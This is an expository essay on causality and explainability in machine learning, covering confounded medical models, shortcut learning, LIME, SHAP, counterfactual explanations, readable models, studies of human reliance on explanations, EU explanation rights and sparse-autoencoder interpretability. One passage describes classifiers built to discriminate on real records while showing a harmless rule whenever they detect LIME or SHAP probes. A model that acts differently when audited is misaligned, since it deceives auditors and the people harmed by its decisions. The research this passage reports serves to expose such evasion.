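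Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 patients with asthma die (5%), compared with 990 of 9,000 others (11%), and that 200 of the 1,000 would have died without intensive care. A model that gives patients with asthma a risk of 5% is then perfectly calibrated, and it is right to rank them below the others. An insurer could use it as it is to forecast deaths under present treatment. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls such a model good for health insurance but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

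Suppose a hospital admits only patients whose predicted risk is above 10%. It sends the patients with asthma home, and deaths among them rise from 50 to 200. The predicted risk of 5% was correct only because doctors had treated these patients as high-risk, and the new policy ends that treatment.

More records of the same kind would not have revealed the danger. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the figures would be the same even if intensive care made no difference and the same 50 patients would have died without it. To find out whether it helped, researchers would have to withhold intensive care from some patients, which would be unethical, or use knowledge from outside the records, as the doctors did.

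Even a trial could leave open the counterfactual question of how many survivors would have died without intensive care. Suppose it confirmed that 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20% without it. The results would be the same whether intensive care saved 150 of the 950 survivors (16%) and killed no one who would otherwise have lived, or saved 200 (21%) and killed all 50 of those who died.

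The researchers knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they decided against using them on patients because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but could be corrected by changing a single weight.

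Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 patients from one of the project's data sets to train and test a newer kind of readable model, in which each feature or pair of features adds a visible score to the total. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and learned the asthma pattern again. It also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

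Doctors can delete such a score or redraw it. In the invented example, if they deleted the score for asthma, the model would predict a risk of about 10% for everyone, which is half the risk that patients with asthma would face without intensive care. To get the right figure, someone would have to supply information that the records don't contain.

### Reading the hospital instead of the lung

Asthma does affect how dangerous pneumonia is, even if the model had the direction wrong. Some models instead rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but have no causal bearing on it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* lists several from chest X-ray models, including the font of a hospital's text labels and whether staff took the picture with a portable machine while the patient was lying down, which is more common with severe illness.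 Another is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, so a model that relies on it identifies patients whose problem a doctor has already found.

A model can use the hospital itself as a shortcut. *RoentMod* explains that hospitals differ in how their X-rays look and in their share of sick patients. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them showing pneumonia, and another supplies 1,000 with only 10 cases. A model that recognised only the hospital, and gave every X-ray from the first one a higher risk, would have an AUROC of 0.78 on the combined set but only 0.50 within either hospital.

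Testing on more pictures from the same mixture wouldn't reveal this model's flaw, so researchers need to test on pictures from other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, and found that performance varied between hospital systems.

A case from 2026 concerns models that predict genetic changes from microscope images of a tumour, which researchers hope will replace some laboratory tests. Dawood, Branson and colleagues, in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, found that these changes often occur together, so a model can predict one by detecting signs of another. For example, a model might predict a mutation in the BRAF gene by detecting microsatellite instability, a different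 abnormality that often accompanies it. The team analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*.

Accuracy fell substantially when the team looked only at tumours that had the accompanying feature. For some tasks, the models also did only modestly better than a prediction from the tumour's grade alone, which pathologists already record. They scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for grade. Fayyaz Minhas, who led the research, compares the models to someone who judges a restaurant by the queue outside. This often works, but it fails when the queue has some other cause.

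### Two different questions about causes

These cases involve two questions that people often confuse: whether a model's grounds are causes in the world, and whether an account of the model names what caused its output. For the readable pneumonia model, "asthma lowered the predicted risk" is a faithful account of the prediction, but "asthma makes pneumonia less deadly" is false.

Caruana and colleagues describe a second model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient it predicted a risk of 93%, and the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including several for chemotherapy. These drugs did raise the prediction, but stopping the chemotherapy wouldn't necessarily keep the patient out of hospital, since the drugs mainly indicate a cancer that may not be responding to treatment. The team writes that the model "is not causal" and leaves it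 to experts to work out why the drugs and the risk are correlated.

The reverse can happen too. A model might predict heart disease from high blood pressure, which is a real cause, and then tell the patient that the reason was cholesterol. Its explanation would be unfaithful even though its grounds were medically sound.

Questions about the model are easier to settle by experiment, because researchers can change its input as often as they like without harming anyone. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer. One model answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Four others used the image, but about half of their originally correct answers stayed the same after the swap. A medical model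 that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that received the X-rays.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a small text-only model trained on questions and answers without the pictures scored higher on a chest X-ray benchmark than leading multimodal models and human radiologists. The leading models also confidently described details such as number plates and expiry dates in pictures they had not been given. These descriptions can't faithfully explain the models' answers, because there was no picture for the answers to depend on.

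Swapping the picture is one of many methods for finding out which inputs a model used. These methods can show that a model relies on a chest drain, but it takes medical knowledge to recognize that the drain is a treatment and not the disease.

### Are language models "causal parrots"?

Unlike the pneumonia models, language models train on text that contains explanations as well as records, including many statements about what causes what. Zečević and colleagues argue that this lets models talk about causes without being able to reason about them. They reason that language models learn from passive data, meaning text the models had no part in producing, and that passive data can't establish what an intervention would do. From this they conclude that models can only repeat causal statements that people have made.

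Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with altitude and temperature. A scientist can measure both in many places and infer that greater altitude makes the air colder. A language model can pick up the same conclusion from Wikipedia. It will pick up false claims the same way, which would explain why models answer some causal questions well and others badly.

The premise that models learn from passive data holds for pre-training, but post-training often rewards a model for the results of its own actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, cite earlier work in which systems trained by acting learned to intervene on their surroundings to discover what causes what. A model that learns programming by changing a line of code and rerunning the tests also runs small experiments.

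The other premise is true of purely observational data, as the hospital records show. But passive data can also include the results of interventions, such as those in a clinical trial report. Lampinen and colleagues point out that reading about an experiment instead of running it doesn't make its results observational. Zečević and colleagues themselves describe a "loop hole" in the theorem, since text can state the causal assumptions that observations lack.

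*Better Think Thrice* (2026) defends a narrower version of the premise, saying that models struggle with counterfactual questions because their training data record only what happened. But people can't observe what would have happened either, and they still reason about it by applying what they know about causes.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that models can only repeat causal facts from their training text. They say that proving this would require tracing those facts in the text, which is hardly feasible. One of their own tests counts against the conjecture. They gave models chains of causes with invented names, such as "quab", "blaong" and "wahrg", and asked whether one thing caused another. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly, while GPT-3 answered none correctly. No training text states what a quab causes, so GPT-4 must have applied a general rule to a new case, which is more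 than repeating a fact, even if it learned the rule from text.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a program can learn to experiment just by watching. They built simulated systems of five variables whose causal links changed each time. The program learned by imitating recordings of an expert, which first changed each variable in turn and then used the results to raise a chosen variable. Variable D never affected variable E in the recordings but strongly affected it in the test. The program still discovered the link through its own experiments and used it to earn close to the maximum reward.

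They found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text prediction. After four worked examples, it could find by experiment which property of an object mattered, even when that property had never been the right one in the examples. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. These were small, tidy problems, and the programs had to be able to intervene when tested. A system or person that can neither experiment nor draw on what others have learned about causes is still subject to the theorem.

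### Causal reasoning in recent models

Tests from 2026 let us check the claim about repetition on newer models. For *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote three multiple-choice questions, one for each of Pearl's levels, about each of 4,145 short passages. To stop models from answering from memory, they used only pairs of events that three leading models did not identify as causally linked when not given the passage.

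GPT-5 answered 93% of the questions correctly when it had to identify a cause or effect in the passage, 82% when it had to predict the result of a new action, and 72% when it had to say what would have happened if something had been different. Gemini 3 Pro scored within a point of these figures. Guessing would give 20%, so the models were clearly reasoning from the passage. The first kind of question was easier partly because the passage often stated the cause outright.

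People don't always reason well about causes either. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems in which two independent causes could produce the same effect. Suppose smoking and colds are unrelated and each can cause a cough. A cold is a likely explanation for a nonsmoker's cough, but a less likely one for a smoker's, because smoking can also explain it.

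The students gave this too little weight. Their estimates for one cause differed by only about 10 percentage points depending on whether the other was present, while most models' estimates differed by much more. Unlike most models, the students also let the presence of one cause affect their estimate of the other before they knew whether the effect had occurred, as if the two causes tended to occur together. An earlier comparison, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), found that two of four older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, did not make the first kind of inference at all.

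The models followed the stated rules more strictly than people did, even when Dettki and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings of characters. This isn't always an advantage. The students seemed to allow for causes that the problem didn't mention, such as an allergy in the case of the cough, and situations outside a test usually have such causes. The problems gave no exact probabilities, so they had no single correct answer.

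These tests supply the causal information, and the model has to use it. Deciding what to find out is harder. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls, and the model could run up to 15 experiments. The team assigned the controls' effects at random, so general knowledge about greenhouses helped little. To pass, a model had to recommend a repair that worked, describe the causes correctly, and identify which signals merely correlated with the problem.

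GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in fewer than 4%, although it was among the best at a related test in which the team specified the causal question. GPT-6 Astra can't have found its repairs by repeating facts from its training text, because the causal links existed only in the simulation. But no model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, where fixing one leaves part of the problem in place.

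The models struggled partly because they had to keep track of the evidence while normally seeing only their latest result and their own notes. When they could see the full history, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run.

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple program that ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output, then tests them in that order. It found working repairs in about 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. So correlation is a good guide to what to test, as long as an experiment follows. But the program could not explain its repairs well, and the models correctly explained the causes for only 55% of their working repairs. An engineer who received a repair without a correct explanation would know which control to change but could be wrong about why it helped, and therefore about what to do if the system changed.

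## Explaining a model from outside: attribution, counterfactuals and simpler models

Swapping one X-ray for another shows whether a model used the image at all. A person rejected by a model usually wants to know more, such as which facts counted in their case, how much each one counted, and what would have changed the decision. Researchers have developed separate methods for answering these questions about a trained model, mostly by altering its inputs and recording its outputs. They call the results post hoc explanations.

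An invented loan makes these methods easier to compare. A bank's model gives each applicant a score out of 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. The formula, which applicants don't see, is

$$\text{score} = 100 - 200 \times \frac{\text{debt}}{\text{income}}$$

One applicant earns €30,000 a year and owes €12,000, so the score is 20 and the bank refuses the loan. Real credit models use many more facts and can rarely be written on one line, but we know this model's formula, so we can check each explanation against it.

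### LIME: a simple model around one case

Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME imitates the model near a single case. For the refused loan, the program invents a large number of applicants with similar incomes and debts and gets the bank's score for each. It then fits a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, to those scores. If $f$ is the bank's model and $\pi(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the invented applicant $z$ becomes less like the real one, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

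$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

By LIME's figures, each extra €1,000 of income adds about 2.7 points to this applicant's score, and each extra €1,000 of debt subtracts about 6.7. These figures are right for small changes, but the applicant needs 30 more points. The figures imply that an income of about €41,000 would be enough. Under the bank's formula, that income would give a score of about 41 and the bank would refuse the applicant again, because approval requires an income of €48,000.

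For incomes above €60,000, the straight line even predicts scores over 100. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the same problem occurs when a model outputs a probability, because a weighted sum can exceed 1. One fix is to fit LIME to the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, but its weights then describe those scores rather than the probability people care about. Another is to squeeze LIME's output into the range from 0 to 1, which makes its weights harder to interpret.

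The invented applicants also cause problems. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME draws them at random, which makes its explanations uncertain. The result also depends on how much they differ from the real applicant. If LIME compared incomes of €30,000 and €60,000, it would find a rise of 40 points, or only 1.3 per €1,000. The person running LIME has to choose how large a difference to use, and nothing in the applicant's case determines the right choice.

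### Shapley values: sharing out the credit

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who contribute to it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted his method to models in 2017 and called it SHAP. Here the players are the facts about the applicant, and the payoff is the gap between this applicant's score and a typical one. Suppose a typical applicant earns €40,000, owes €6,000 and scores 70, so the gap is −50.

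| Score | Debt €6,000 | Debt €12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income €40,000 | 70 | 40 |
| Income €30,000 | 60 | 20 |

Start from the typical applicant and change one fact at a time. Changing the income first costs 10 points, and the debt then costs 40. Changing the debt first costs 30 points, and the income then costs 20. The Shapley value of a fact is its average effect over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

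Here $S$ contains the facts that came before fact $j$ in a given order, and $v(S)$ is the score when only those facts have the applicant's values. Income gets −15 and debt gets −35, which add up to −50. With 20 facts there are more than two billion billion orders, so programs usually estimate the average.

The shares depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If the typical applicant also owed €12,000, debt's share would be 0 and income's would be −20, even though neither the bank's formula nor the applicant had changed.

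### The smallest change that wins approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Their method searches for an altered case $x'$ that gets the desired output $y'$ and is as close as possible to the real case $x$:

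$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{m_j}$$

The factor $\lambda$ grows until the search reaches the desired output. The term $m_j$ measures how much fact $j$ usually varies between people, and dividing by it makes euros of income comparable with euros of debt.

The refused applicant could get the loan by owing €4,500 less or earning €18,000 more. If debts typically vary by €3,000 and incomes by €10,000, dividing each change by the typical variation gives a distance of 1.5 for the debt and 1.8 for the income. The explanation uses the smaller distance, so it would be "You would have got the loan if your debt had been €7,500". If debts varied by only €2,000, the debt distance would be 2.25 and the advice would be to earn more.

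Either statement is exactly true of the model, because the program has run the model on the altered case, but it stays true only while the bank keeps the same model. The language models that proposed counterfactuals about themselves had no such search. On image classifiers, the same kind of search can also find changes that flip the label but are too small for a person to see, and these counterfactuals are correct but explain nothing to a user.

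### When two inputs are copies

LIME and Shapley values are attribution methods, which give each input a number for its influence. These numbers become ambiguous when inputs are correlated. Suppose the bank stores income twice, once from the application form and once from the tax return, and the two columns always agree. The model uses only the first. Suppose also that everyone has a debt of €12,000, so income accounts for the whole gap between the typical applicant's 40 points and this applicant's 20.

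One standard version of Shapley values, called interventional, fills in each missing column without regard to the others. Setting the first column to €30,000 lowers the score by 20 points and setting the second doesn't change it, in either order, so the shares are −20 and 0. Another version, called conditional, uses the expected score given the known columns. The income is known from either column, so whichever comes first in the order accounts for all 20 points and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each column gets −10.

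The interventional answer correctly identifies the column that the model uses, while the conditional answer identifies the columns that help predict the score. Someone checking whether the bank uses a forbidden fact, such as ethnicity, needs the interventional answer, because the conditional one can attribute the score to a fact that the model never uses.

But the interventional version relies on scores for applicants who can't exist, with €30,000 in one column and €40,000 in the other. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit this. They built classifiers that discriminated on real records but followed a harmless rule whenever they detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations often pointed to that rule.

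### Scrambling the network

A picture gives a model many thousands of inputs, so researchers usually display the attributions as a heat map, called a saliency map. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Other kinds process the gradient further to produce cleaner maps.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on the network they are supposed to explain. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. The scrambled network can no longer recognise anything, so a map of its reasons should look very different. The plain gradient and a method named Grad-CAM passed this test. Maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even after the team scrambled several upper layers.

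In a second test, the team trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and some maps again looked much the same. The team also noted that some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so people may find such a map plausible whether or not it is faithful.

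Alexander Binder and colleagues objected in 2023 that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers' strongest signals in place, which limits how much even a faithful map should change. It is therefore risky to rank methods by how much their maps change. A map that hardly changes at all still fails the test, and passing is only weak evidence of accuracy, since a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what they do.

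### An impossibility theorem

SHAP passes no such simple verdict, because it does depend on the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether its numbers reveal what would happen if an input changed. Their theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the difference between this case's output and the average output.
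- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the share it would have had on its own.

SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

When only one input varies, completeness alone determines its attribution. If everyone's debt is again €12,000 and the applicant scores 20 against an average of 40, income gets −20. Suppose a second bank has the same average and also gives this applicant 20, but its score falls slightly as income rises from €30,000 to €33,000, perhaps because of a scheme for low earners. Income gets −20 there too, even though a small raise would help the applicant at the first bank and hurt at the second.

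Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible. Choose any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, and some model has both. Now suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Call the user's worst-case chance of being right about rising models the specificity, and about falling models the sensitivity. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

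Tossing a coin already reaches the limit, with 0.5 for each. A rule that is right at least 90% of the time about every rising model must be wrong at least 90% of the time about some falling ones.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that the comparison group includes cases outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Linear models don't meet this last condition, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

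The worst case is the most debatable part, since a real bank's model may be nothing like the awkward one in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues reply by proving that even in a very simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time under mild conditions. They also ran experiments on eight standard data sets, training ten networks on each and testing 20 examples per network. They measured each input's true effect by varying that input alone by up to 10% of its range and recording the output.

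SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. LIME and gradient methods could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Despite these results, a gradient still reliably shows the effect of very small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs, which is also how a counterfactual search works. SHAP's numbers are still valid for their intended purpose, dividing the gap between a prediction and the average among the input features, but it is a mistake to read "income −15" as a prediction of what a raise would do.

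*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which just one group of inputs is correlated. As a way around the problem, it proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs instead of single ones. In the loan example, the two income columns together get −20 under either version of Shapley values.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use models that people can read from the start for high-stakes decisions, instead of relying on methods that explain a model from outside.

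She starts by claiming that a post hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere. If it did, the bank could throw the model away and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, as LIME's line was wrong at €41,000. This premise holds for explanations that imitate the whole model. It applies less to a tested counterfactual, which is exact but covers only one altered case.

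Rudin then argues that such errors matter when a decision affects someone's freedom, health or money. The person can't tell whether the explanation they were given is wrong, and a court or doctor has to judge both the model and the explanation. Secret models also make ordinary mistakes hard to notice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, can use up to 137 facts about a person, and a typing error in one of them may change the result without anyone seeing why.

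The most disputed premise is that readable models lose little or no accuracy. Rudin limits this claim to data whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. Her group produced a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

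In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO invited teams to build a black-box model from real credit applications and then explain it. Rudin's team found that the best black box was less than one percentage point more accurate than a readable model, and entered the readable one instead. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model likewise did at least as well as random forests, which combine hundreds of decision trees. Rudin also expects such results on theoretical grounds, because when many different models fit a data set about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

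Rudin concludes that a seller who wants to use a black box should first have to show that no readable model does as well. The evidence supports this for credit scores and criminal records. It is weaker for images, although her group has built bird classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples and come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks.

For language, the usual reply is that nobody has built a readable model that matches a large language model. Rudin's premise about accuracy doesn't cover raw text, so her argument doesn't establish that such a model is possible. Her argument may still be a reason to limit what language models are allowed to decide. A bank could use a language model to find the income and debt in an applicant's documents, have a clerk check the two numbers, and use a readable formula to make the decision.

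### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An accurate explanation can still fail to help its reader. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with the help of a language model, whose replies were sometimes wrong. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the replies, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong replies when the model also gave its sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

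Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar result when they combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether statements were true. People were right about 59% of the time without help, 74% with ChatGPT's explanations and 73% with Wikipedia passages, which took longer to read. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, accuracy fell to about 35%.

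Doctors can be misled too. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with breathing failure. Some also saw a model's prediction, with or without a heat map meant to show which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The team deliberately biased some of the predictions, for instance by making the model overdiagnose pneumonia in older patients.

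| Model's predictions | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians alone were right 73% of the time, and biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heat maps for those predictions highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have warned clinicians. But showing the heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the lost points, a difference that could be due to chance.

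Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) looked for conditions in which explanations do help. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check, people followed wrong suggestions less often. When checking took as much effort as solving the maze, the explanation helped little. This fits the other results, since a heat map or a persuasive paragraph doesn't usually let a reader check the answer.

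Readable models have this problem too. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual flats, apparently because they had too much to take in. A readable model lets experts find its faults, as the doctors did with asthma, but Rudin's argument also depends on someone setting aside time to look for them.

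The earliest test of LIME was of that kind. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment was small and had no comparison group. *Why Should I Trust You?* distinguishes trusting a prediction from trusting a model, which may explain why the results look better here than they did with the clinicians. The students could compare several explanations and notice the same bad reason recurring, while the clinicians had to decide about one patient at a time.

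### What the law asks for

In the European Union, an applicant can demand an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit as insufficient. According to the judgment on the legal database BAILII, the agency told her only that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

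The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to an explanation. The agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

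The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, so it can also apply when an employee makes the final decision. It gives the affected person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), takes this to mean that the GDPR's right comes first where both could apply. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except when the system is used to detect fraud.

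Article 86 is formally in force, but it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't delay the chapter that contains Article 86. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III. But Article 86 depends on the rules in Chapter III that classify systems as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), those rules won't apply to credit scoring and the other listed uses until 2 December 2027.

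Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The GDPR right doesn't depend on these dates, though proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

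The words "actually applied" require explanations to be faithful, and LIME and SHAP meet that requirement poorly. LIME describes a linear model that the bank never used. SHAP's shares depend on which applicants the bank chooses for comparison, so a bank that wanted to play down the role of debt could choose people who owe a lot.

Counterfactuals come closest to what the Court suggested, since they are short, true of the model and don't reveal the formula. But one counterfactual can leave out the fact that matters most. Suppose the bank also deducted 10 points from everyone in certain postcodes, including this applicant. It could truthfully tell the applicant that a debt of €6,000 would have won approval, and not mention the postcode. BEUC wants explanations to let people recognise when someone has broken the law, which would require the bank to list the data it used and say what difference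 each fact made.

With the original formula, the bank could meet the whole demand by quoting its rule: "We lend to people who owe no more than a quarter of their yearly income." If a bank let a language model judge applicants from their letters, it would have no such rule to quote. It could still change the amount of debt stated in a letter and run the model again, several times if the answers varied. But a letter contains hundreds of details that might have affected the decision, including its tone and spelling, and someone would have to think of testing each one.

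## Human concepts and machine concepts: can the inside of a model be put into words?

An explanation of a language model's answer can be complete and exact and still mean nothing to a person. Every answer has one: the input, the model's parameters, and the arithmetic that produces the output from them. Reading the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model at one number per second would take about 250 years, and the reader would still have no idea why the model turned down a loan.

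Interpretability researchers try to replace that list with a shorter account in terms people already use, such as "this part responds to mentions of Texas". Such a label may be wrong, or it may correctly describe only a small share of what happens. Some parts may also stand for things that people have no word for.

### Parts with a name

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with. For each token, a neuron in a language model computes a number, its activation, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to the token's other activations. If a neuron became active only on mentions of Texas, and its pattern made "Austin" more likely, researchers could label it "Texas".

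Many neurons don't seem to fit any such label. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

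Suppose a network has two neurons and uses the activations (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for cars and (1, 1) for Korean text. Each neuron is then active for two unrelated things. The pair of numbers still identifies the concept, as long as cats and cars rarely appear together.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that found the features for known and unknown names, tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a constant $b$ plus a sum of directions $d_i$, one per feature, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$:

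$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training reduces the error of this sum plus a penalty on the total strength, so the program tends to use few features to explain each case. In the example, (1, 1) could mean a cat and a car, with a strength of 1 each and a total of 2, or Korean text, with a strength of 1.41 along the diagonal. Korean text has the lower total, so the program represents (1, 1) as Korean text.

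Bricken and colleagues want people to be able to say both when a feature is active and what it does to the later computation. Evidence about when a feature is active is only correlational, and sparse autoencoders can find sensible-looking features even in networks with random weights. To test a label properly, researchers change the feature and watch the output. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

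Several features that act on one another form a circuit. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates features for Texas, and these promote "Austin". Researchers traced this circuit with the method they also used on Haiku's addition. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that "Texas" was the right label, because a wrong label would have given no reason to expect Sacramento.

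Accounts like this cover a modest share of what models do. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in a set of 34 million features. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million features, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The team that traced Haiku's circuits got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

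In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully breaking models down into readable parts. The team now works mostly on more immediate questions, such as what caused a particular piece of misbehaviour.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that sparse autoencoders may have been largely unnecessary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Three years earlier, the median neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied had scored 0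 out of 14 for readability.

Cammarata argues that many neurons that look mixed have spread step by step from one idea to related ideas. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a random mixture.

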